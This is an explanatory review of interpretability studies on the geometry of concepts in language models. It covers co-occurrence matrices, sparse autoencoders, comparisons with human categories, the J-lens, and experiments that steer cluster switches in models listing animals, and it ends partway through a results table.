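A language model predicts the next token from everything before it, so counts of word pairs don't fully describe its task. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) replace these counts with a table that has a column for each context and a row for each word. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. If four of twelve words follow a context, those four get 2/3 and the other eight get −1/3.

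Words that can follow the same contexts have similar rows, even if the words don't appear near each other. For example, "apple" and "tulip" may never appear in the same sentence, but both can complete "the organism that grows roots is".

The table isn't square, so the analysis uses singular value decomposition, which splits the table into components much as eigenvectors split a square matrix. Each component has one number per word, one number per context, and a singular value that measures its size. Zhao and others had already shown that, under idealised conditions, training aligns the word and context vectors with components of this kind, although the model never constructs the table.

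Zhao and Thrampoulidis showed this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The largest component separated animals such as dog and shark from plants such as apple and tulip, and animal attributes such as "hunts in groups" from plant attributes such as "uses sunlight for food". The second component separated mammals from other animals.

A component's singular value also predicts when the model learns it. In a simplified version of training, learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value, so a component with twice the singular value takes half as long to learn. A small two-layer transformer trained on the organism sentences followed this order. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), it distinguished animals from plants. Finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200.

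The results on ordinary text are less clear. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia articles. Single components were mostly uninterpretable. Grouping words by their signs on the top five to seven components produced recognisable but largely grammatical or formal groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They attribute this to the short contexts and small samples, and they found richer groups in the word vectors of OpenAI's GPT-2. They identified the groups by inspecting each group's most typical words, so the results illustrate the theory but don't measure how well it fits.

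The proof also assumes idealised conditions that are far from practice. It treats every context's vector as freely adjustable and requires at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, whereas Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for its 256,128 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a model with fewer dimensions than words learns only the largest components, and a preliminary test on artificial data supported this. If so, having too few dimensions would favour broad groups over fine distinctions, as in the two-dimensional version of the seven-word tree.

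### Semantic groups that appear early and fade

In the table, contexts are similar when the same words can follow them. But most long contexts appear only once in a training set, so each has a single next word, and contexts with different next words have nothing in common. When all the next words are equally common, the theory of neural collapse predicts that contexts with the same next word eventually get the same vector, while those with different next words end up equally far apart, whatever their meanings.

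Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, examined how models can learn related meanings when every context has exactly one correct answer. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages with this property. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs combined a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The input "768, dark red, small circle" had the answer "red circle". Training treated the eight possible answers as equally different, so "red circle" was no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

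The researchers compared the similarities between the models' final-layer vectors with two reference patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity is the number of attributes that two inputs share. In the collapsed pattern, only inputs with the same answer are similar. Early in training, the similarities correlated strongly with the semantic pattern, and for some models the correlation was close to 1. That correlation then declined, while the correlation with the collapsed pattern kept rising until training ended at epoch 10,000. The largest models showed the strongest early grouping and the strongest later collapse. The early rise in correlation with the semantic pattern remained when the researchers compared only inputs with different answers, so it wasn't a side effect of grouping inputs with identical answers.

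In a second language, with 10,000 inputs, the answer depended on the categories of a subject and a verb. The semantic pattern again appeared early and then weakened, but the vectors didn't collapse completely. In a third language, with 2,000 inputs, a word's position in a sentence tree determined which category mattered. The semantic groups peaked later and were still faintly visible at the end, most clearly in the narrowest models.

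A simpler model may explain why the grouping appears. It represents a context by adding up the vectors of its words and scaling the result to a fixed length. Contexts that contain the word "red" share its vector, so a training step that adjusts this vector for one context moves them all. Zhao and colleagues derived the effect of the first training step under simplified starting conditions. With 100 inputs per answer, a red circle's vector moves towards the direction for "red circle" with weight 201, towards each answer that shares its colour or shape with weight 100, and towards "blue star", which shares neither, with weight 0. Related contexts therefore move together at first, even though their answers differ. Later training separates them because the model can still lower its error by distinguishing "red circle" from "red square" more confidently.

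A large language model probably doesn't reach the collapsed stage. These experiments repeated the same small dataset up to 10,000 times, whereas language models are typically trained on most of their text only a few times. Full collapse also requires at least as many dimensions as possible answers, which Gemma 2B doesn't have. Short contexts, such as the first few words of a document, do recur with different continuations, which could help maintain the groups. The experiments show that semantic groups can arise without shared next words, but not how long they last in a model of realistic size.

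### Which concept the model names

These theories predict how concepts are arranged, but that isn't enough to predict which ones a model will generate. The arrangement determines which words' scores rise together. If "lion" and "tiger" have similar unembeddings, a residual stream state that raises the score of one will usually raise the score of the other, so a list of animals is likely to continue with related ones. But the state depends on the prompt, the preceding words and the rest of the network, and the theories don't describe how it changes. They therefore can't predict where a list starts, when it moves from big cats to other animals, or how the model avoids repeating "lion".

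They are even less informative about output concentration, because both matrices discard word frequency. PMI divides by the words' frequencies. The table of contexts and words records only whether a word ever follows a context, so after "Time is a" it would contain a 1 for both "river" and "thief" even if "river" were a hundred times more common. Adding frequency back wouldn't be enough, since a concept's frequency in the training text doesn't by itself predict whether it becomes a favoured answer.

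## How concepts are grouped inside trained models

The statistics of text make it likely that a model will group related concepts, but a trained network could still arrange them differently, so researchers look for groups in the model's own vectors. Some of the patterns they find would also appear in random vectors or result from the method of measurement, so the strength of each study's evidence depends largely on what it compared its pattern with.

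### Categories in the output vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the requirement that a vector for "animal" should make animal words more probable without changing their probabilities relative to one another. Adding a vector to the final state of the residual stream changes each word's score by an amount that depends on its unembedding. If the "animal" vector also favoured dogs over owls, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

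The paper makes this precise with four definitions:

- A binary feature is whether the output has an attribute, such as being about an animal. Each attribute has a set of words, and the set for "mammal" includes "dog" and "tiger".
- One attribute is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's words, as "bird" is to "animal".
- Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, like the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes.
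- A vector is a linear representation of a feature if adding any positive multiple of it to the state raises the probability of that feature, but doesn't change the probabilities of concepts that are subordinate to it or causally separable from it.

If such a vector exists for "animal", every animal word must have the same dot product with it, because otherwise adding the vector would favour some animals over others. With a suitable choice of origin, the vector's dot product with every non-animal word is 0.

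For example, in a simplified space with two coordinates, "owl" is (1, 1), "dog" is (1, −1) and "oak" is (0, 0). The vector (1, 0) represents "animal", because its dot product is 1 with owl and dog and 0 with oak. The vector (1, 1) represents "bird", because its dot product is 2 with owl and 0 with the others. At the state (0, 0), all three words are equally probable. Adding the animal vector raises the combined probability of owl and dog from 67% to 84%, and the two remain equally probable. Adding the bird vector instead raises owl from 33% to 79%, while dog and oak both fall to 11%.

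In this example, the bird vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1), a refinement at a right angle to it. Park and colleagues prove that the same holds for every subordinate concept with vectors of this kind:

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

The step from mammal to bird is likewise at a right angle to the step from plant to animal.

A category with several subcategories becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with a subcategory at each corner. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) defined this shape as the convex hull of the subcategories' vectors, which contains all their weighted averages. Three subcategories usually form a triangle, and four, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a tetrahedron.

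Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3 and found that the predicted right angles approximately held. Before measuring the angles, they centred the unembeddings and rescaled them to vary equally in all directions, which doesn't change the model's probabilities if the states are adjusted to match. The theory covers only the last step of the computation, which turns states into probabilities.

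### Right angles without a hierarchy

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, argues that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The objection is strong for polytopes because almost any three points form a triangle, so finding one is no evidence about how a model represents mammals, birds and fish. A more demanding prediction is that the words in each category cluster at that category's corner of the triangle. In a reply to the critique, Park, the first author of the original paper, acknowledged that the real words are slightly dispersed around the corners.

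Right angles can also arise because a category shares words with its subcategory. Park gives the example of an arbitrary "parent" set, {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}, and a "child" set with only the first three words. Suppose the six word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each set's vector is the average of its word vectors. The dot product of parent and child is then 3 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/6. The dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × 1/36, which is also 1/6. The parent is therefore at an exact right angle to the difference between child and parent, even though the words are unrelated.

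The parent and the difference are no longer at right angles if the two sets have no words in common. When the parent contains only France, scientist and diamond, the cosine between the parent and the difference is −0.71 instead of 0.

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines, and the second version added several. Randomly chosen parents did not produce right angles, so high dimensionality alone can't explain them. Shuffled unembeddings did produce them as long as the sets shared words. When the researchers split the words so that the sets no longer overlapped, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones. This is the best evidence in the exchange that related meanings contribute to the pattern.

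Nava and Wyart applied the same test to embeddings they had built from co-occurrence alone. The difference between child and parent was again nearly perpendicular to the true parent, but not to a shuffled one. The pattern therefore doesn't imply that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

In this comparison, Nava and Wyart estimated each concept's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so a parent and child still shared many words. Shuffling the parents removes both the shared words and the true relationship, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Nava and Wyart's eigenvector tests avoid this problem by comparing individual words and give the statistical explanation firmer support.

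An arrangement that comes from word statistics could still be useful to the model. Nava and Wyart accept this but argue that usefulness doesn't produce the arrangement. Angles between output vectors can't show whether the network uses the hierarchy, because both explanations, word statistics and usefulness, predict nearly the same angles.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A word's unembedding is the same in every text, whereas the residual stream in a middle layer depends on everything the model has processed so far and combines many concepts in one vector. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to split this vector into interpretable parts. Its encoder turns a state *x* into thousands of numbers *fᵢ*, most of which are 0. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction *dᵢ* and adds up the results, plus a constant *b*:

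*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ dᵢ*

Training minimises a loss such as

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖*f*‖₀ is how many of the numbers are not 0, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use a large part of its dictionary for every state, and the individual directions would be hard to interpret.

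Each direction is called a feature, and it fires when its number is high enough. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts in which it fires. The method assumes that each concept has its own direction and that concepts combine by addition. If a concept doesn't fit these assumptions, an autoencoder will still produce features for it, but there may be no single feature that represents the whole concept.

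### Features that fire together

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) was an early attempt to measure how such features are arranged. The researchers first looked for parallelograms and trapezoids. The classic parallelogram comes from word embeddings, where the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In a trapezoid, the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, like those from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern. The researchers computed the differences between all pairs of features in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters, and grouped similar differences, but found mostly noise.

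They then examined the model's own activations at layer 0, using pairs of words with known relations. Word length, which is irrelevant to meaning, was the largest source of variation between the pairs. Linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate known groups, removed such distractions and revealed much clearer parallelograms and trapezoids. But this method is designed to make groups compact, so some improvement on the same data is expected. The evidence is also about early word representations and doesn't show that the autoencoder's features form parallelograms.

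The results were clearer for larger groups, which the researchers call lobes. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which features of a layer 12 autoencoder fired in each block of 256 tokens. This autoencoder has about 16,000 features, of which 41 are active at a time on average. They tried several measures of how often two features fire in the same blocks, and the phi coefficient matched the geometry best:

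φ = (*m₁₁* *m₀₀* − *m₁₀* *m₀₁*) / √(*A*(*N* − *A*) *B*(*N* − *B*))

Here *m₁₁* is the number of blocks in which both features fire, *m₀₀* is the number in which neither fires, and *m₁₀* and *m₀₁* are the numbers in which only one fires. One feature fires in *A* of the *N* blocks, and the other fires in *B*.

Suppose that two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. By chance, both would fire in 10 blocks, and φ would be 0. If both fire in 50 blocks, φ is (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / 90,000 = 0.44. A simpler measure, the proportion of blocks in which both features fire or neither does, would be 0.90, but it would be 0.82 by chance because most features are inactive most of the time.

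Li and colleagues grouped the features by φ, without using their directions. With two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

They then tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions:

- They grouped the features a second time by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured the agreement between the two groupings with adjusted mutual information. This score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly permuted labels.
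- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features it had not seen. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

These tests rule out chance, but the number of standard deviations measures how reliable a match is, not how close it is. With thousands of features, even a weak match can be many standard deviations from chance. The lobes are also much broader than the clusters in a list of animals. Lions, sharks and hamsters could all belong to the prose lobe, so the lobes can't explain a switch from one group of animals to another.

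### Concepts spread over several features

Some concepts vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and the time of year. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the states for such a concept often form a curve or surface, called a manifold, where nearby points have similar meanings. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a cycle, and colours lie on a curved surface where position reflects hue and lightness.

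An autoencoder could represent the cycle of weekdays in different ways. In capture, a small, fixed group of features describes every day, and only their strengths change from day to day. In tiling, each feature covers part of the cycle, perhaps a single day. Dilution is a form of tiling in which many redundant features overlap.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on the Llama states and found dilution: the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies. In the case of calendar years, many features fired for a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, while others were related to the decade. A researcher looking at just one of these features could easily misunderstand what it represents.

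The directions of the features were a poor guide to which ones belong together. In one test, the researchers took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures and tried to recover the three groups with five similarity measures. Cosine similarity between the directions failed, while two measures of joint activity gave the clearest groups. One of these estimates whether two features directly promote or suppress each other after accounting for the rest. Nine features are a small sample, but cosine similarity could be expected to fail under tiling, because features for different parts of a manifold need not have similar directions.

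This is compatible with the lobes, which are broader and depend on activity anywhere in a block of 256 tokens. Features for Monday and Thursday could both fire in one diary entry without firing on the same word. A search for neighbouring directions may therefore distinguish code from prose but miss the concept of a weekday.

### Comparing model clusters with human categories

Many of these studies take their categories from WordNet or from the model itself. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) instead used categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. It combined 48 items from a 1973 study by Eleanor Rosch, 552 from her 1975 study, and 449 from a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The 1,049 items belong to 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. People had rated how typical each item is of its category. An orange, for example, is a more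 typical fruit than a squash.

The researchers compared these data with vectors from more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding text. Others were encoders such as BERT, which process a whole text at once and mainly produce representations of it. For each model, the study used the input embeddings and the states in every layer for sentences such as "This is a robin." It also included the older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe.

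Shani and colleagues measured agreement with people using k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. They used as many clusters as there were human categories and scored the match with adjusted mutual information. The score averaged about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. The comparison somewhat favors the later layers because the best layer was chosen by its score.

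The models therefore recover many human categories, though far from perfectly. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe also came close to the best layers of modern models. These results fit the view that much of the grouping comes from fairly simple word statistics. The grouping also forms early in training. In the open model OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

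Agreement between models and people was much weaker within categories. The researchers measured an item's typicality in the model by the cosine similarity between the item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. For input embeddings, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most decoders. Correlations were even lower in the layers that best separated the categories.

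The models may still have information about typicality despite this result. A single cosine to the category name may reflect other things, such as how often the two words appear in similar sentences. Typicality could also lie along another direction or be reflected in the probabilities of the model's answers, which this test didn't use. But a researcher can't infer from a compact cluster of bird vectors which bird the model ranks as most typical, let alone which it will name first.

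### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, at the expense of meaning. They based this on a score that combines two costs:

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × distortion

*I*(*X*; *C*) is the information, in bits, that an item's cluster provides about which item it is. For |*X*| items in clusters of sizes |*C_c*|,

*I*(*X*; *C*) = log₂|*X*| − (1/|*X*|) Σ |*C_c*| log₂|*C_c*|

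Eight items in one cluster give 0 bits, two clusters of four give 1 bit, and eight separate clusters give 3 bits, so broader categories take fewer bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster, so it is high when a category contains dissimilar items. The weight β was 1 in the study. A lower *L* means a better balance between few categories and compact ones.

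The models' clusters had a lower *L* than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. The authors interpret this to mean that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep less compact categories that support flexible reasoning.

However, the method favours this outcome. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 4 and a seal at 5. K-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, for a distortion of 0.25. People who sort the animals into birds and mammals pair the robin with the penguin and the bat with the seal, for a distortion of 4. Both groupings use 1 bit, so *L* is 1.25 for the model's clusters and 5 for the human categories.

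K-means chooses clusters to minimise this distortion. The human ratings don't include vectors for the items, so the distances have to come from an embedding, and people did not form their categories to be compact in that embedding. In the example, the lower score shows only that the model's arrangement differs from the biological classification. A fairer test would also measure the categories in a space based on people's similarity judgements.

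The score also depends on the scale of the vectors, because doubling all the distances quadruples the distortion but leaves the number of bits the same. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between *L* and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The agreement on category boundaries is therefore better supported than the claim about compression.

### Whether the model uses its clusters

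A cluster that is easy to find may have no effect on what the model writes. Word length was the main source of variation in the layer 0 comparison by Li and colleagues, but this is not evidence that the model organises its answers by word length, because later layers may not use a group that is prominent in an earlier one.

To find out whether a group affects the output, researchers have to change the model's state and see how the text changes. Bhalla and colleagues did this for some of their manifolds and found that the arrangement of the values affected the answers, at least in the tasks they tested. When they moved the state gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. The probabilities changed in a similar way when the model had to name a colour from its numerical code or describe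 a temperature in words.

An equivalent experiment for animal lists would move the model's state from big cats towards sea animals partway through a list. If the model uses these groups to choose the next animal, this change should make sea animals more probable than an equally large change in a random direction would.

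## How a model produces a list and moves between clusters

A language model that lists cities or animals has to keep finding items that fit the request without repeating any it has already named. Researchers have traced both tasks through the network for lists of three facts. For long lists of animals, they have also looked for internal changes that come before a switch between clusters, and have altered the model's state to cause such a switch.

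### Promoting answers and suppressing used ones

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied requests such as "List three cities from China". A model could avoid repeats by identifying the answers it has already given and then raising only the score of a new one. Alternatively, it could raise the scores of all its answers at every step and then lower those of the used ones.

To find out which happens, they applied early decoding to two post-trained models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Early decoding takes a vector *z* that an attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and computes what this addition contributes to the score of each possible next token:

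scores = *U* · norm(*z*)

*U* contains the unembeddings of all the tokens, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output. The addition makes a token more probable if the token's score is positive and less probable if it is negative. Yan and Jia used the same rescaling factor for every layer, which makes the contributions comparable.

The results fit the second possibility. In the middle layers, attention raised the score of the subject, such as "China". From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including those already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of the answers already listed, and the MLPs' scores for them also fell there. In the last few layers, both attention and the MLPs raised the answers' scores again, especially those of new answers.

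Suppose, for example, that the MLPs give Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou scores of 6, 5 and 4. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so if no other tokens compete, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Once the model has named Beijing, the late layers subtract 4 from its score. Beijing's probability falls to 4% and Shanghai's rises to 71%, which makes Shanghai the most likely city to come next in the list even though its score is still 5.

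Yan and Jia describe this as promoting all possible answers, but they tracked only the three that the model gave. The scores show that a model promotes its second and third answers while it is still producing the first, but not whether it also promotes the Chinese cities it never names.

The study also covers only cases in which the model knew the facts, because it includes a list only if all three answers were correct. The mechanism could be different when a model guesses. Llama gave three correct answers for 122 of 168 countries, but for only 261 of 2,077 musicians and 1,285 of 8,790 actors. Mistral's results were slightly lower. Some of the rejected answers were probably right, since the data were partly out of date and film titles had to match exactly. Each model also received only one wording of the request per topic.

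### How the subject and earlier answers contribute

Early decoding gives the total contribution of a layer's attention, which combines information from every earlier word. Yan and Jia introduced Token Lens to isolate the part that comes from one word or phrase. An attention head gives each earlier token *j* a weight *pⱼ* and multiplies the weight by a vector *vⱼ* that carries the token's information. Token Lens adds up these products for the chosen tokens only:

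*a* = Σ *pⱼ vⱼ*

It combines the results from all the heads in the layer, as the model does, and then applies early decoding. In the late layers, the part that came from an earlier answer had a negative score for that answer, so attention to an earlier "Beijing" makes the model less likely to repeat it.

An MLP can use an earlier word only after attention has brought in information about it. To measure this indirect use, Yan and Jia set the attention weights from the last position to the chosen word to 0 in every layer and compared the MLPs' scores with and without this knockout. When the chosen word was the subject, the knockout lowered the scores the MLPs gave the answers. When a model lists a country's cities, attention therefore supplies information about the country, and the MLPs use it to promote the cities.

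Knocking out an earlier answer made the MLPs suppress that answer less and promote new answers less. So "Beijing", once given as an answer, lowers its own score and raises the score of "Shanghai", though not by as much as "China" does.

The same process could produce clusters in a longer list. If "shark" suppresses itself but promotes "whale", the list tends to stay with sea animals. This is an inference from Yan and Jia's results, because they did not test whether an answer promotes related answers more than unrelated ones.

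A separate test confirmed that both the subject and the earlier answers matter. The researchers added random noise to the vectors of one or the other, then restored the original output of selected components. Restoring the most important components raised the probability of the model's original answer by about 0.55. Restoring attention outputs mattered most at the last position in the middle layers, where the subject arrives. When the noise was added to the earlier answers, restoring attention outputs also mattered in the final layers, where suppression takes place.

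Knockouts are harder to interpret because the rest of the network can compensate. When Yan and Jia stopped the last position from attending to itself, the MLPs gave all three answers higher scores than before. The change after a knockout may therefore understate or distort the missing information's normal effect. These methods also don't show whether an MLP retrieves a fact from its own weights or amplifies one that an earlier layer retrieved.

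### Reading the middle layers with the J-lens

A list of three cities is too short to study switches between clusters, and the states that matter for switching may lie in the middle of the network, where early decoding is less reliable. Early decoding assumes that the direction that means "shark" at the output also means "shark" in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for changes in these directions between layers.

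A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the final state changes when one number in a middle-layer state changes slightly. The J-lens for a layer is the average of these tables over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*)

*h*(*t*) is the state in that layer at position *t*, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the final state at the same position or a later one. The average includes later positions, so the lens can detect words that the model may say some time from now. Multiplying a middle-layer state by *J* translates it into the directions of the final layer, and the model's own unembeddings then give a score for every word:

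lens scores = *U* · norm(*J h*)

Suppose states have two coordinates, and the unembeddings of "shark" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the later layers swap the coordinates, a middle-layer state of (3, 1) becomes (1, 3) at the output. Early decoding of the middle-layer state gives "shark", while the J-lens correctly gives "dog".

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested the lens mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, the model had to think of a member of a category and then name it in one word. When it was about to name a sport, the lens showed "soccer". The researchers replaced the soccer component of the state with an equally large rugby component, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, 88% of such swaps put the new word among the model's five most probable answers. The lens's directions therefore affect which member of a category the model names.

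The J-lens scores every word in the vocabulary, but only a few are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the states that can be formed by adding together a small number of J-lens directions, usually at most 25. They choose these directions together to avoid counting nearly identical ones twice. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's states.

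Researchers who study animal lists simplify the J-space to the 25 words with the highest lens scores. Several of these words, such as "sea", "ocean" and "water", may express one idea. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) argues that such redundancy may inflate even the original estimate of 25 active concepts.

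Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team studying the internal workings of language models, replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In the same collection, he calls the J-lens a useful but noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and report others wrongly. He expects these errors to matter more when researchers use the lens to change a model's state than when they use it only to read that state.

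### Signs of a coming switch

Leckie and colleagues used the J-lens to examine animal lists from Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a fifth model, Llama-3.2-3B, only in the other tests because it had no ready-made lens. Each model wrote 100 lists of up to 200 tokens. The average list length ranged from 36 animals for Gemma-2-9B to 65 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the average cluster size ranged from 2.2 to 3.2 animals.

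Just before naming an animal, all five models gave it a lower probability if it began a new cluster than if it continued one. The J-lens showed the same difference in earlier layers. An animal's lens score rose as its turn approached, but it rose less if the animal began a new cluster. Immediately before the animal appeared, the lens scores for the two cases differed by 0.21 to 0.39 standard deviations, depending on the model.

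Leckie and colleagues then tested whether a model leaves a category when it runs out of animals to name. They counted the animals in the J-space that belonged to the current category and were not yet on the list. For example, if the J-space contains shark, whale, dolphin and octopus, and the list already has shark and whale, the count is two.

Switches became more common as this supply fell. The correlation between supply and switching ranged from −0.31 to −0.50, depending on the model and layer depth. In Qwen, it was reliable only in the middle layers. A correlation of this size leaves most switches unexplained. It could also arise even if the J-space played no special role, because each animal named leaves fewer in the category.

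For this reason, the researchers compared the J-space supply with the number of animals in the whole category that the model had not yet named. The J-space supply predicted switching better in three of the four models, but mostly not in the same layers:

| Model | Layers where the J-space supply predicted switching better |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | First four fifths |
| Gemma-2-2B | Last fifth |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last fifth |
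| Qwen2.5-7B | None |

The result for Gemma-2-2B also depended on the size of the J-space. With 15 words instead of 25, the J-space supply was the better predictor in the middle layers too. With five words, it was the worse predictor at every depth. Therefore, only Gemma-2-9B gives stable evidence that the middle layers contain a supply of animals whose decline predicts a switch.

Leckie and colleagues also tracked non-animal words related to a category, such as "water", "Africa" and "pet". "Water" had a higher lens score while a model was listing sea animals than during unrelated clusters, most clearly in the middle layers. In three of the four models, the score for the next category's label began to rise before the model switched to that category.

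This early rise was small. In Gemma-2-9B, the lens score for the coming category's label was higher than its level before unrelated switches by 0.16 one item before the switch and by 1.71 at the switch. The large difference at the switch is unsurprising because a word such as "shark" should activate "water". In Qwen, the score for the coming category's label was below the comparison level just before the switch, so there was no sign of the category in advance.

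Labels of other categories also tended to rise before a switch, then dropped when it happened. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the categories compete and that the winner suppresses the rest. The pattern could also appear if the model became less certain about the next animal, which would raise many alternatives at once.

### Steering a list into another category

To test whether the signals before a switch help cause it, researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. The J-lens can supply this vector. If *u* is the unembedding of "shark", a small change δ in a middle-layer state changes the score of "shark" by about

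*u* · (*J* δ) = (*J*ᵀ *u*) · δ

*J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. Among all changes of the same length, the one along *J*ᵀ*u* raises the score most. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, averaging the Jacobians preserves this property, so the resulting vector is the small change that raises the score most on average across contexts.

Leckie and colleagues built two kinds of vector for each target category. For the first kind, they computed *J*ᵀ*u* for every single-token animal in the category, scaled each result to length 1 and averaged them. For the second, they used the vector of a category label such as "water". They scaled the resulting direction *d* to length 1 and added it to the state *h*:

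*h* ← *h* + *s r d*

Here *r* is the average length of the states in that layer, and *s* sets the strength. With *s* at 0.5, the added vector was half as long as a typical state. If the vector is at a right angle to the state, adding it turns the state by about 27 degrees. That is a large change, so the argument about small changes gives a reason for choosing this direction but doesn't guarantee the result. Qwen's lists broke down easily under steering, and the researchers set *s* to 0.25 for that model.

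Each trial took an unsteered list and cut it off in the middle of a cluster outside the target category. The model then continued the list with the vector added. The outcome was whether the next animal belonged to the target category. There were 100 trials for each category.

Both kinds of vector worked in all the models with a J-lens. In Gemma-2-9B, the animal vectors led to the target category in up to 68% of attempts, and the label vectors in up to 45%. Without steering, the model switched categories at 29% of steps, counting switches to any other category.

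The 68% came from layer 40 of 42. Little computation remains after that layer, so adding the vectors of sea animals there is close to raising the scores of their names directly. The result confirms that the vectors work as intended, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally chooses a category.

The label vectors are more informative because "water" is not an animal. They worked best in the middle or later-middle layers (layer 32 in Gemma-2-9B). The later layers apparently turn a general push towards water into the name of an animal. Some of the effect may be more direct, since the vector for "water" may already point partly towards "whale" and "shark".

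The scoring was also slightly generous. If the target is water animals and a list moves from a lizard to an alligator, the attempt counts as a success, even though both are reptiles and the step isn't a switch. The paper describes no random-direction control for this experiment. A random push is unlikely to favour one chosen category, but it can make a model switch more often, as the researchers found in their next experiment.

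### A general direction for switching

A model might also represent switching in general, whatever the old and new categories are. To test this, Leckie and colleagues collected the model's states just before each new animal and marked which ones came before a switch. They used principal component analysis to reduce each state to 30 numbers, one for each direction in which the states varied most. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict switches from these numbers and tested it on categories it had not seen during training.

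In Gemma-2-9B, the predictions were best at layer 26. Given one state from before a switch and one from before a continuation, the classifier ranked the pre-switch state higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It reached 87% with states from the position of the new animal, but by then the switch has already happened. In all five models, the states moved further along the classifier's direction as the end of a cluster approached.

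The classifier gives each of the 30 directions *wⱼ* a weight β*ⱼ*. Adding up the weighted directions gives a single switch direction in the residual stream:

*d* = Σ β*ⱼ wⱼ*

The researchers scaled *d* to length 1 and added it with a strength of 0.5 to encourage switching or −0.5 to discourage it. They again steered Qwen more weakly, at 0.1 and −0.1. As a control, they added random directions perpendicular to *d* at the same strength.

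At layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the results were close to what a switch signal should produce. The switch rate rose from 0.29 to 0.70 with positive steering and fell to 0.07 with negative steering, while the random directions left it near 0.3. Other layers and models gave less consistent results:

| Model and layer | No steering | Towards switching | Random control | Away from switching | Random control |
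|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 26 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
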